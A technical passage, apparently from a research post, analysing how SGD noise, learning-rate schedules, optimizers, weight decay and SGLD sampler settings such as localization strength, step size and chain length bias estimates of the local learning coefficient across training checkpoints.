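*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives this variance in a more general form that covers many directions at once. In its simulations, with 10,000 independent runs of 1,000 steps each, the measured variance matched the formula at every learning rate where SGD is stable. As ηh approaches 2, the variance grows without limit, and beyond 2 the weights diverge. Older theories that treat SGD as a continuous process leave out the ηh in the denominator, so they underestimate the noise floor at high learning rates. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves the same formula for Gaussian noise.

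The curvature has cancelled out of ηc/(4B). A steep direction keeps the weight closer to the floor, but being a given distance away costs more loss there. Curvature comes back through c. For a model trained on log loss whose predicted probabilities match the data, the variance of the per-example gradient equals the curvature, so c = h. Liu and colleagues call this common approximation "somewhat crude", and in their linear regression test with batches of 100 it made the predicted variance slightly too large. With c = h, the excess loss summed over all directions is about

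ΔL ≈ η·tr H / (4B)

where tr H is the total curvature. For η = 0.1, B = 512 and tr H = 1,000, that comes to 0.049. At nβ = 4,621, the default for 50,000 examples, this excess lowers λ̂ by about 226. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, once the weights have settled, it lowers λ̂ by about 23. The estimate has risen by about 200 with no change in the solution.

| Sampling strength nβ | Shift in λ̂ at η = 0.1 | Shift at η = 0.01 | Rise in λ̂ after the cut |
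|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 1.3 |
| 4,621 | −226 | −23 | 203 |
| 72,000 | −3,500 | −350 | 3,200 |

These figures assume weak localization and chains long enough to reach the floor. Otherwise the shifts are smaller.

A shift of 226 matters less when λ is larger. Averaged over many checkpoints, a quadratic direction of curvature h contributes 1/2 − nβηh/(4B) to the estimate, which in this example is negative when h is above about 2.2. The average estimate falls short of λ by a fraction nβηh/(2B), with h averaged over the quadratic directions. If the total curvature of 1,000 comes from 1,000 directions of curvature 1, λ is 500 and the average estimate is 274 before the cut and 477 after it. If it comes from 100,000 directions of curvature 0.01, λ is 50,000 and the same shift is less than half a percent of λ.

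A checkpoint is a single draw from the jitter, so its excess loss also varies. With 1,000 directions of curvature 1, the excess loss differs from its average by enough to move λ̂ by about 10 in either direction. The jitter in these directions stays correlated for only about 1/(ηh) = 10 steps, so checkpoints saved hundreds of steps apart vary independently. Measuring this scatter requires several checkpoints from a stretch of training in which nothing else is changing.

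SGLD also adds noise, but its samples stay above the floor as its step size shrinks. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) compares it with SGD. In Langevin sampling, the variance of the added noise is proportional to the step size, so the average height above the floor tends to a constant, which is 1/(2nβ) per direction in the notation used here. In SGD, the random part of a step is η times the gradient error, so its variance is proportional to η² and the height goes to zero with η. Lowering the learning rate therefore lowers the checkpoint relative to the sampler's fixed height, which is why the estimate depends on the schedule.

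### After the learning rate falls

The noise floor drops as soon as the learning rate does, but the weights take time to reach it. Suppose the learning rate changes from η to η′. The variance in each direction closes the gap between its old value and its new one by a factor of (1 − η′h)² per step. Most of the gap has closed after about

1/(2η′h) steps

Liu and colleagues derive the same factor for a run that starts exactly at a minimum and heats up. The settling time is proportional to 1/h, so steep directions settle quickly and shallow ones can take longer than the rest of training. At η′ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 needs about 50 steps, one of curvature 0.1 about 500, and one of curvature 0.01 about 5,000.

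A valley with 500 directions of curvature 1, 4,000 of curvature 0.1 and 10,000 of curvature 0.01 also has a total curvature of 1,000. The table shows how λ̂ changes in this valley after η is cut from 0.1 to 0.01, with B = 512 and nβ = 4,621.

| Steps after the cut | Rise from h = 1 | Rise from h = 0.1 | Rise from h = 0.01 | λ̂ relative to its floor value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −226 |
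| 50 | 64 | 8 | 0 | −154 |
| 500 | 102 | 51 | 2 | −71 |
| 5,000 | 102 | 81 | 13 | −30 |
| 50,000 | 102 | 81 | 20 | −23 |

The estimate jumps and then rises slowly for thousands of steps. If the training program saves a checkpoint every few hundred steps, the jump falls between two checkpoints and looks like a sudden transition. The slow rise could easily be mistaken for gradual growth in complexity. Whether it appears depends on the sampler. Chains as short as those Lau and colleagues ran on image classifiers barely move along directions of curvature 0.01, so they would miss most of the final increase of 20.

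Some excess loss comes from incomplete descent rather than noise. In shallow directions, the weights may still be far from the floor when the learning rate is cut, and they then approach it more slowly because each step only multiplies their displacement by 1 − η′h. *Accelerated Convergence of Stochastic Heavy Ball Method under Anisotropic Gradient Noise* (2023) proves that on some quadratic losses, SGD needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number (the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest), whatever the batch size or schedule. With a condition number of 10,000, reducing the excess loss tenfold on those losses takes at least about 2,000 steps. So even a checkpoint from the end of a run, after the learning rate has gone to zero, can have excess loss in its shallowest directions.

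The calculation also assumes that the valley keeps its shape. In a real network, the curvature at the weights can change after a learning-rate decay, and that can separately change λ̂.

### When the learning rate rises

Raising the learning rate has the opposite effect. If the weights start near the noise floor, the floor rises and λ̂ falls. λ̂ falls faster than it recovers after a cut of the same size, because the settling time depends on the new learning rate. A direction of curvature 1 takes about 5 steps to settle when the learning rate goes from 0.01 to 0.1, compared with about 50 when it goes from 0.1 to 0.01.

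*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) shows this asymmetry in the loss of language models. When the learning rate fell linearly over 100 to 2,000 steps and then rose again, the loss kept falling for about 300 to 1,100 steps after the rise began, with longer delays after steeper cuts. When the learning rate rose first and then fell, the loss lagged by only about 100 to 300 steps. The quadratic valley explains both results. Just after a steep cut, the weights are still far above the new noise floor, so they keep descending even as the learning rate climbs. At the top of a rise, the learning rate is high, so the weights adjust quickly.

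Warmup is different because the weights start far from a minimum. The noise floor rises during warmup, but the excess loss left from the starting weights is much larger and falls at the same time. The curvature may change too. In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) searched thousands of schedule shapes for a small image classifier and hundreds for a small language model, and the best ones had both warmup and gradual decay. For linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, the optimal schedule had decay but no warmup. This suggests that warmup helps through something the quadratic model leaves out, and they cite earlier work that attributes most of its benefit to curvature. A fall in λ̂ during warmup is therefore consistent with the rising noise floor, but the noise floor alone cannot predict the whole curve.

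Later rises in the learning rate are cleaner tests because they heat a network that has already settled. They occur when a schedule cycles the learning rate, or restarts warmup when training continues on new data. Both Tissue and colleagues' fitted law and the quadratic valley model predict that the loss will rise and λ̂ will therefore fall, and that both changes will reverse when the learning rate comes back down.

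### Momentum, Adam and other optimizers

With momentum μ, each gradient moves the weights by η on the first step, by ημ on the second, and so on. The steps add up to η/(1 − μ), which acts as the effective learning rate. Liu and colleagues' exact result for the excess loss in one direction is

ηc / (4B(1 − μ)) × 1/(1 − ηh/(2(1 + μ)))

The second factor is close to 1 unless the learning rate is near its stability limit. At the common setting μ = 0.9, the first factor makes the noise floor ten times higher than that of plain SGD at the same η. In the example with η = 0.1, λ̂ would fall short by about 2,260 instead of 226, and reducing η to 0.01 would bring the shortfall back to 226. So a paper's stated learning rate is of little use for estimating displacement unless the paper also gives the momentum.

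Momentum also changes the settling time. In shallow directions, it multiplies the time by 1 − μ, as expected from the effective learning rate. In steep directions, the running sum of past gradients limits how fast the variance can shrink. Each step multiplies the variance by at least μ, so at μ = 0.9 no direction settles in much less than 10 steps.

Adam divides the step for each weight by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Near the floor the gradient is mostly noise, so this square root is about √(c/B), and the weight has an effective learning rate of η·√(B/c). Putting that into ηc/(4B) gives an excess loss of about

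η·√(c/B) / 4

per weight, if the weights line up with the directions of the quadratic. The noise floor is proportional to the size of the noise, where for SGD it is proportional to the variance. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives the same contrast for SignSGD, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. It also finds that noise slows the convergence of SignSGD but not of SGD, which fits the effective learning rate above, since more noise makes Adam's steps smaller.

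Under Adam, the total curvature no longer determines the shift in λ̂. With c = h, each direction's excess loss is proportional to √h, so shallow directions contribute a larger share than under SGD. For example, with η = 0.001, B = 512 and nβ = 4,621, the shift is about −51 for 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and about −510 for 100,000 directions of curvature 0.01. The total curvature is the same in both cases, so SGD would give the same shift. Settling times also vary less between directions under Adam, because they scale as 1/√h instead of 1/h. A direction 10,000 times shallower than another takes 100 times longer to settle under Adam and 10,000 times longer under SGD. After a cut in the learning rate, λ̂ should therefore rise more smoothly with Adam, with less separation between the initial jump and the slow creep that follows.

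Adam can jitter even when the batches add no noise. If a weight's gradient shrinks as it nears the floor, the running average that Adam divides by shrinks too, so the step stays about as large. Liu and colleagues calculate that when the gradient noise vanishes at the floor, Adam without momentum has variance η²(1 + c′)/4 in every direction, where c′ measures the strength of the noise. Setting c′ to zero leaves η²/4, the variance of a weight that steps back and forth between −η/2 and +η/2. Because the variance is proportional to η², a tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers it a hundredfold. When the noise is constant, the same cut lowers Adam's variance only tenfold.

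The running average of squared gradients typically covers about the last 1,000 steps, so it also delays the response to a new learning rate. When the learning rate falls and the gradients shrink, the divisor still reflects the larger gradients from before the cut. Adam's steps are therefore too small at first and grow as the old gradients drop out of the average. This part of the displacement depends on the optimizer's state, so it can't be determined from the weights and learning rate at the checkpoint.

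Liu and colleagues find that natural gradient descent, which rescales each step by the inverse of a matrix of squared gradients, still jitters when every batch contains the full dataset, whereas SGD, with or without momentum, does not. Two optimizers that reach the same valley can therefore leave their checkpoints at different heights, and λ̂ will then differ even if the degeneracy is the same.

### Weight decay

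Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain SGD, weight decay of strength κ amounts to adding a penalty κw²/2, so training settles away from the minimum of the plain loss, as in the earlier one-weight example. If the plain loss in one direction has its minimum at w₀, the weight settles where the two gradients cancel, at a distance κw₀/(h + κ) from w₀. The excess in the plain loss is

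hκ²w₀² / (2(h + κ)²)

This extra loss is small in steep directions, where the curvature keeps the weight near the minimum, and in very shallow ones, where being far from the minimum raises the loss only slightly. It is largest where the curvature equals κ, reaching κw₀²/8.

The excess loss, summed over all directions, is at most κ/8 times the squared norm of w₀. With κ = 0.0005 and a squared norm of 1,000, this bound is 0.0625, which would lower λ̂ by 289 at nβ = 4,621. A network would reach the bound only if its whole norm lay in directions with curvature near 0.0005, so the real shift should be much smaller.

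The learning rate does not appear in this formula. Lowering it removes the jitter but does not change the offset from weight decay. The offset matters most in shallow directions, where it develops slowly. A direction with curvature 0.0005 and weight decay 0.0005 takes about 5,000 steps to settle at η = 0.1 and 50,000 at η = 0.01.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, applies weight decay separately from the gradient scaling. Its weights settle where the average gradient equals −κ·w times the square root of the running average of squared gradients, so their offset from the plain minimum depends on the optimizer's state. Noisier gradients, for example from smaller batches, increase this running average, and weight decay then pulls the weights further from the minimum. Bergsma and colleagues describe AdamW's weights as a running average of past updates over roughly 1/(ηκ) steps. With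 the typical κ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, this is 10,000 steps, and cutting the learning rate tenfold makes it 100,000. In directions where the loss exerts little force, the weights at a checkpoint can therefore reflect training conditions from thousands of steps earlier.

Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying the weights before them by a constant does not change the output. Only the direction of these weights matters, and the learning rate for the direction is η/‖w‖². Gradient noise lengthens the weights and weight decay κ shortens them, so weight decay controls the effective learning rate through the norm. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) derive the long-run state for networks in which all the weights behave this way. Assuming the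 noise is equally strong in every direction, they find that the weight norm under SGD with a fixed learning rate settles at a value proportional to (η/κ)^(1/4). The training temperature, which sets the height of the noise floor, is then proportional to √(ηκ).

This changes the prediction for a decay. Right after a tenfold cut, the norm hasn't changed, so the effective learning rate is a tenth of what it was. The weights then slowly shrink towards their new norm, and the effective learning rate climbs back to about 32% of its original value. In the earlier example, the shift in λ̂ would go from −226 to about −23 and then drift to about −71. The estimate would rise steeply and then decline, again without the network reaching a new solution. The decline is slow. With κ = 0.0005 and η = 0.01, the norm adjusts on a timescale of about 50,000 steps, and after that many steps the shift would have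 reached only about −34. Real networks also have weights that don't precede a normalization layer, so they should follow this curve only in part.

Varying weight decay therefore changes the noise floor as well as the preference for small weights. Naganuma and colleagues found that the strength of weight decay has a large effect on which schedule shape works best. This is consistent with weight decay and the learning rate jointly controlling the noise, though their experiments do not isolate the mechanism.

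### Where the quadratic picture fails

The noise floor depends on c, which is not fixed for a given network. Gradient noise nearly vanishes when a model fits every training example almost perfectly, as in the deep linear network tests. For a squared-error loss L, the noise is roughly proportional to L. An image classifier with nearly zero training loss may therefore have a negligible noise floor at a constant SGD learning rate, and cutting the rate should barely change λ̂. In language models, by contrast, the loss and the gradient noise both stay well above zero because text is unpredictable.

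Noise that depends on position also changes the shape of the jitter. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a one-weight linear regression exactly and finds a long-run distribution with a power-law tail, so large displacements are much more common than under a Gaussian. The tail depends on the learning rate and batch size, and above a certain learning rate the average error is infinite. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) argues that such heavy tails are generic for the squared-error loss. If so, the average excess loss is a poorer guide to any one checkpoint, and λ̂ could occasionally dip sharply at one checkpoint and recover by the next.

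Liu and colleagues' formulas hold for any noise with a finite covariance, Gaussian or not, because the average of a quadratic loss depends only on the mean and variance of the weights. They confirmed this in simulations with heavy-tailed and skewed noise.

A more basic limit is that many directions in a neural network are not quadratic at all. If the noise has the same strength in every direction and the learning rate is small, there is still a simple answer. SGD then visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where the temperature T is ηc/(2B). This has the same form as the distribution that defines λ̂, so the average excess loss is λT, and the average estimate is

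λ̂ ≈ λ·(1 − nβT)

The noise floor is lower at a more degenerate solution. If two solutions have the same nβT and it is below 1, their estimates are in the right order but closer together than the true coefficients. If it is above 1, both estimates are negative and the more degenerate solution gets the higher one. Lowering the learning rate raises every estimate by an amount proportional to λ.

Real batch noise is weaker in flatter directions, so this formula is only a rough guide. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) develops a theory that allows for degenerate minima. It uses the LLC as a dimension for the low-loss region and models SGD as diffusion through a porous material. The long-run distribution in this model also has the form exp(−L/T), but the temperature T depends on the local value of λ as well as on the learning rate. The derivation assumes large batches and,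 like the formula above, describes a steady state that training may not reach. In the paper's experiments, the weights late in training moved more slowly than ordinary diffusion would predict.

After a learning-rate decay, the excess loss in a quadratic direction shrinks exponentially, but in a direction where the loss is w⁴, plain gradient descent leaves an excess of about 1/(8ηt)² after t steps. At η = 0.01 and nβ = 4,621, this excess at least cancels the direction's contribution of 1/4 to λ̂ until about step 1,700, and it still cancels a tenth of it at step 5,400. The creep at the end of the λ̂ curve can therefore last longer than it would with only quadratic directions, and it comes partly from the degenerate directions that the LLC is meant to detect.

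### How much the loss falls in practice

The best evidence for the size of the noise floor in a real network comes from runs that hold the learning rate constant and then lower it. The fall in loss is roughly an upper bound on the excess loss that the decay removes, because the network may also learn while the learning rate falls. Multiplying the fall by nβ gives the largest rise in λ̂ that a lower noise floor could explain. This conversion is approximate because these studies mostly measure loss on held-out text, while the sampler uses training data.

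*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next word. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced their final loss by a constant 2.45%, and the pattern held for models with 3 and 10 billion parameters. For a loss of 3, the reduction is about 0.07, which would raise λ̂ by at most 1.6 at nβ = 22 and at most 340 at nβ = 4,621.

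Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found that the improvement is not constant. They trained ordinary language models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. Each run held the learning rate constant, then decayed it to 0.00001 over the last 20% of the tokens. The loss fell further during the decay at higher learning rates and with smaller batches, as ηc/(4B) predicts. It also fell further when the decay came later in training and in larger models. A larger model has more directions in which its weights can jitter, so the model-size trend is also consistent with the noise floor, although other explanations are possible.

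The two studies may disagree less than it seems. The diffusion study tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. If the best learning rate grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, η/B stays roughly constant, and so does the noise floor. Ajroldi and colleagues compared runs across the whole grid, including combinations far from optimal, so η/B varied much more.

Another result from the grid is hard to explain without a noise floor. Among runs whose learning rate had not yet decayed, the smallest rate on the grid, 0.00025, gave the lowest loss. After decay, the best learning rate was up to four times higher. A high rate evidently moves the weights further down the valley but keeps them higher above its floor until the decay.

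Tissue and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss at every step, with a separate term for the drop caused by lowering the learning rate. Each change in the learning rate takes effect gradually, over roughly 100 to 1,000 steps depending on a memory setting. They fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, then used it to predict the loss on longer runs with five schedules, with average errors between 0.15% and 0.32%. These predictions are accurate enough to show that the loss follows the schedule in a regular way, but too coarse for correcting an LLC estimate at the default sampling strength, because errors of that size in a loss near 2.7 correspond to about 20 to 40 units of λ̂ at nβ = 4,621.

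*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fits a similar term, with a memory of about 250 steps, for models that train on both text and image captions. The benefit of the decay grows with model size for text but is about the same at every size for captions, so a single percentage would not describe both, even within one model family.

The final learning rate also matters. Most large language models have used a schedule that lowers the learning rate to 10% of its peak, according to Bergsma and colleagues, whose examples include GPT-3, Llama 2 and Pythia. Under the SGD formula, such a schedule leaves about a tenth of the noise floor at the final checkpoint. Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay to zero performed better across a range of model and batch sizes, by a margin that grew with the length of training. A 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with 80 training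 tokens per parameter under decay to zero than with 200 under tenfold decay. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also reports consistently higher loss when the learning rate stops at a nonzero value.

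## How sampler settings let curvature into the estimate

A learning-rate schedule can change λ̂ even if every checkpoint sits exactly at the valley floor. The true λ ignores curvature, but the localized posterior does not, because the pull towards the checkpoint stops the chain from spreading as far as a shallow valley would allow. At the floor the displacement term vanishes and each quadratic direction contributes r/2, so

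λ̂ = ½ Σ a/(a + γ), with a = nβh

where the sum runs over directions. This equals λ, which is one half per direction, only if a is much larger than γ in every direction.

In a valley with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.01, sampling with nβ = 100 and γ = 1 gives a = 1 in each direction and an estimate of 250, although λ is 500. If the curvature halves, the estimate falls to 167, but λ stays at 500.

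| Curvature h | a = nβh | λ̂ | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 167 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 333 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 455 | 500 |
| 1 | 100 | 495 | 500 |

A given proportional change in curvature shifts the estimate most in directions with h close to γ/(nβ). Much steeper directions already contribute close to the maximum of 1/2, and much shallower ones contribute only about nβh/(2γ), which is small but proportional to the curvature. At the settings of the two-layer language model (nβ = 22, γ = 100), γ/(nβ) is 4.6. If every direction's curvature is well below that, halving all the curvatures roughly halves the estimate.

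Strong localization shrinks the contribution of degenerate directions even more. Without localization, a direction with loss cw⁴ contributes 1/4 for any c. At the language-model settings, with c = 1, it contributes about 0.006, while a quadratic direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.09. The quadratic direction therefore contributes 15 times as much, when the true ratio is 2. Doubling c roughly doubles the 0.006, so even a degenerate direction's contribution depends mostly on its steepness.

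Raising nβ weakens the effect of curvature on the estimate, since a grows with nβ while γ stays fixed. The effect of excess loss instead grows with nβ. A small nβ therefore makes the estimate less sensitive to displacement but more sensitive to curvature.

### Chains that are too short, and steps that are too long

A short chain favours steep directions too, even when γ is negligible. With the pull included, the earlier formula for a chain of T steps gives, for a direction that starts at the floor, a contribution of

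(r/2)·(1 − exp(−ε(a + γ)T))

The sampler settles along the direction only once ε(a + γ)T is above about 1. Well before that, the direction contributes about εaT/2 to the estimate, which is again proportional to curvature.

The sampler settings determine which limit matters. For each limit on its own, the table gives the curvature at which a direction contributes 1/4, half of its full 1/2.

| Settings | Limit set by γ | Limit set by chain length |
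|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, 100M parameters | 0.000014 | 0.01 |
| Image classifiers | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| Two-layer language model | 4.6 | none |

For the image classifiers, γ is too weak to matter much, but the chains' 3,000 steps are so small that a direction of curvature 0.25 gets only halfway to settling. For the language model, γ pulls strongly enough that every upward-curving direction settles within 200 steps, so all the discounting comes from γ. The deep linear networks passed their accuracy test despite a limit of 0.01, probably because Lau and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly between −10 and 10, which gives them a mean square of about 33 and makes the curved directions steep.

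A step that is too long causes the opposite error. With x = ε(a + γ), each update multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − x/2. The chain settles at a variance that is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − x/4), which inflates the direction's contribution by the same factor. The excess is under 3% at x = 0.1 and 33% at x = 1, and the contribution doubles at x = 2. Beyond x = 4 the chain diverges. Rising curvature therefore raises λ̂ here as well, this time by making the sampler inaccurate in the steepest directions.

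### Curvature follows the learning rate

This matters for a training curve because curvature changes during a run, and the learning rate is one of the main reasons. With learning rate η, SGD is unstable in directions where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so the weights leave any part of the valley that is more sharply curved than this. Networks trained at a constant rate tend to drift towards higher curvature until they reach this limit (progressive sharpening), then hover around it (the edge of stability). Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the limit tenfold and lets the drift resume.

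Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, tracked sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) in small transformers trained on web text with AdamW. At each of three learning rates, sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the stability limit during the long constant phase of the schedule, and rose again during the decay. They also trained small image classifiers using SGD with constant learning rates η, where sharpness climbed to around 2/η.

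This evidence carries over to λ̂ only in part. For the transformers, the sharpness is that of the preconditioned Hessian, in which Adam's running average of squared gradients rescales each weight. This sharpness can rise because the running average shrinks, even when the raw curvature that affects plain SGLD doesn't change. The SGD experiments avoid this problem but don't include a learning-rate decay.

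When γ is weak and the chains are long, the largest curvature matters least to λ̂, because the steepest direction already contributes its full 1/2. Under those settings, λ̂ would change if directions with curvature near γ/(nβ), or near the chain-length limit, became sharper or flatter, but the experiments did not measure those directions. The evidence is more directly relevant under strong localization. At the language-model settings, a direction's contribution rises from 0.15 to 0.23 when its curvature increases from 2 to 4.

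A schedule can sharpen all directions at once by shrinking the weights in layers before normalization. Shrinking them by a factor s multiplies every curvature by s². In the fully normalized networks that Sadrtdinov and colleagues analysed, a tenfold cut in η eventually shrinks the weight norm by a factor of 1.8, which raises the curvature by a factor of 3.2. In the example of 1,000 directions with a = 1, this would raise λ̂ from 250 to 380 over tens of thousands of steps. The same shrinking also raises the noise floor, which slowly lowers λ̂ and would work against this rise.

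To compare the sizes of the curvature and excess loss effects, suppose a valley has 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and the batch size is 512. In one case, the learning rate decays from 0.1 to 0.01. In a separate case, the curvature doubles.

| Sampler settings | Rise in λ̂ from the lower noise floor | Rise in λ̂ from doubled curvature |
|---|---|---|
| nβ = 22, γ = 100, 200 steps of 0.001 | 0.3 | 63 |
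| nβ = 4,621, γ = 1, 3,000 steps of 0.0000002 | 190 | 29 |

At a high learning rate, the checkpoint sits higher above the valley floor and the valley is flatter, and both effects lower the estimate. After the learning rate decays, either effect or both together should therefore raise λ̂, even if the solution's degeneracy has not changed.

The evidence does not show that published λ̂ curves mostly reflect curvature. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, for instance, λ̂ kept rising after the total curvature began to fall.

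### Chains that escape

So far the chain has stayed in the valley where it started, but it can also *escape* to a region of lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* reports escapes in small autoencoders that made some estimates negative. The experimenters could not predict which critical points a training run would pass, so they sampled every checkpoint with the same settings (500 full-gradient steps of size 0.001, with γ = 1).

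For the separate estimates at the 18 known critical points, the hand-tuned step sizes ranged from 0.00005 for the lowest-loss group to 0.0000005 for the highest, a hundredfold range within one tiny model. All were far smaller than the 0.001 used along the training runs. Each chain ran for 10,000 steps and γ was only 0.1, so the small step sizes kept the chains near the critical points, rather than a stronger pull toward them.

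Small steps work partly by limiting how far the chain can travel, which depends on ε·T. This product is 0.5 at the largest of these step sizes and 0.005 at the smallest. Suppose a direction curves downwards with h = −0.1 and nβ is 587, the default for their 5,000 examples. At the largest step size, a small displacement grows by a factor of e about every 680 steps, so the chain escapes well before step 10,000. At the smallest, the same growth takes about 68,000 steps, so the chain doesn't escape.

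However, the smallest step size also keeps the chain from fully exploring the directions that curve upwards. After 10,000 steps, a direction with h = +0.1 has reached only a quarter of its full contribution. Reducing the step size gives a good estimate only if the upward directions settle before the chain moves far along the downward ones, which requires the upward curvatures to be larger than the downward ones.

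This leaves some doubt about the tuned estimates. They increase with step size, from between about 0 and 1 at the smallest to between 7.7 and 9.9 at the largest, so the groups that got less time also got lower values. The three points with theoretical coefficients are all in the group with the largest step size, so their close agreement doesn't show that the estimates at the smallest step size are accurate.

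Escape from a true minimum is different, because the chain has to cross a barrier. The chain is about exp(−nβb) times as likely to be at the top of a barrier of height b as at the floor. For b = 0.1, that factor is about 0.1 at nβ = 22 and negligible at nβ = 4,621. A small nβ therefore makes it easier for the chain to cross into other valleys, so keeping it local requires a stronger γ, which makes the estimate depend more on curvature.

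Chains can also diverge, with the weights growing without bound. For the loss w⁴, an SGLD step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started whenever w² is larger than 1/(εnβ), and the chain then diverges within a few steps. A smaller step size moves this boundary further out but never removes it. At nβ = 4,621 and ε = 0.0000002 the boundary is at w ≈ 33, while the chain typically stays within 0.1 of the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for the standard SGLD convergence guarantees to hold. They call SGLD's success in practice an open theoretical problem.

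### Calibrating the sampler

Since λ̂ depends on the sampler settings, researchers choose them with a calibration run and then usually keep them fixed. For their image classifiers, Lau and colleagues calibrated once for each set of experiments and used the same settings at every checkpoint of every run in the set, so that the estimates would be comparable. But the same settings affect the estimate differently at flat and sharp checkpoints.

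Suppose someone tunes the sampler at the final checkpoint of a run, where the learning rate is low and the minimum is sharp. There are 1,000 directions of curvature 1, nβ is 4,621 and γ is negligible. A step size with x = 0.1 and a chain of 50 steps gives an estimate of about 500, which is the true λ. At an earlier checkpoint with the same λ but curvature 0.1, each direction reaches only 39% of its contribution after 50 steps, so the estimate is about 200. The estimate therefore rises by 300 between the two checkpoints because the chain was too short for the earlier one.

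Tuning at the flatter checkpoint instead makes the estimate at the final checkpoint about a third too high, because the step size is ten times larger and gives x = 1 there. If the curvature had grown more than fortyfold, the chain would diverge. Earlier checkpoints can also have steep downward curvature, which lets the chain escape in ways that would never happen at the final checkpoint.

The main diagnostic that Lau and colleagues recommend is an acceptance rate, which their appendix borrows from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. That algorithm corrects the numerical errors of Langevin sampling by rejecting some of its steps. It compares the probability of moving from the old weights to the new ones with the probability of moving back, and accepts the step with a probability that drops as the two diverge. SGLD accepts every step, so the acceptance rate is used only to detect errors.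 Lau and colleagues suggest calculating it on about one step in twenty and tuning ε until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95.

The appendix gives the adjustment backwards, recommending a larger step when acceptance is too low. Low acceptance indicates numerical error, which grows with ε, so the step should be smaller. The appendix's acceptance formula also assumes noise of variance 2ε, so applying it to the SGLD update, whose noise has variance ε, requires halving the step size first.

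In a quadratic valley with many directions, an acceptance rate of 0.9 corresponds roughly to Σx³ = 1, and 0.95 to Σx³ = 0.25. Because x is cubed, a direction ten times steeper than another counts a thousand times as much. The acceptance rate therefore depends mainly on the steepest directions and hardly at all on whether the shallow ones have settled. With 1,000 equal directions, an acceptance rate of 0.9 corresponds to x = 0.1, and keeping the same accuracy with more directions requires a smaller x. This fits Lau and colleagues' experience that larger deep linear networks needed smaller steps and longer chains.

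The acceptance rate helps to spot a calibration that no longer fits, but only if it is recorded at every checkpoint. In the example above, the step size tuned at the sharp checkpoint gives an acceptance of about 0.997 at the flat one, a sign that the steps are too short, while the step size tuned at the flat checkpoint gives an acceptance near zero at the sharp one. Lau and colleagues saw a similar spread among their deep linear networks, where using a single step size per model size left some networks with low acceptance.

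The other standard check is the loss trace, which plots the loss of the samples against the step number. If the trace is still rising, the chain has not settled, and Lau and colleagues warn that the estimate can be far too low even when the rise is slow. For example, in a hypothetical valley with 500 directions of curvature 1 and 10,000 of curvature 0.01, λ is 5,250, but their image-classifier settings give an estimate of about 370, or 7% of the true value, after 3,000 steps. Over the last 300 steps the estimate rises by only about 5%, which changes the sampled loss by 0.004. Noise between batches could easily hide that rise and make the trace look flat.

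An escape is easier to see because the loss drops below its starting value, often suddenly. But at a displaced checkpoint, the loss also drops below its starting value when the chain is working correctly.

Setting nβ to m/log m for a sampler batch size m, as Hoogland and colleagues do, also affects the calibration. Gradient noise from the batches adds to the sampler's own noise and raises its variance by a fraction of about ε(nβ)²c/(4m), where c is the variance of the gradient across examples. With c = 1, m = 100 and ε = 0.001, nβ is about 22 and the fraction is about 0.001.

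The default nβ for the two-layer language model's training set of roughly five million sequences is about 324,000. At that value, keeping the extra noise at 1% would require an ε of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and a direction of curvature 1 would take about 80,000 steps to settle. The small nβ makes sampling practical, but it also makes λ̂ depend on the batch size m, which is not a property of the network. With γ = 100, a valley with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 gives an estimate of about 90 for batches of 100 and about 300 for batches of 1,000.

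Using the same random seed at every checkpoint reduces the noise in a curve, because each chain then uses the same batches in the same order and the same Gaussian noise. At two minima with the same quadratic shape, the excess loss from the Gaussian noise is identical at every step, so most of the sampling error cancels in the difference between their estimates. Errors from γ, short chains or displacement remain, since they do not come from random noise. Sharing a seed also makes a curve look more precise than it is, because an unlucky seed shifts every point in the same direction. Measuring the scatter requires repeating the whole curve with other seeds.

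Some implementations, including Hitchcock and Hoogland's, use the loss on the chain's first batch as the baseline instead of the loss on the full dataset. If losses vary between examples with a standard deviation of 1, a baseline from a batch of 2,048 is off by about 0.02, which shifts λ̂ by about 100 at nβ = 4,621. With a batch of 100 and nβ = 22, the shift is about 2.

### A benchmark for samplers

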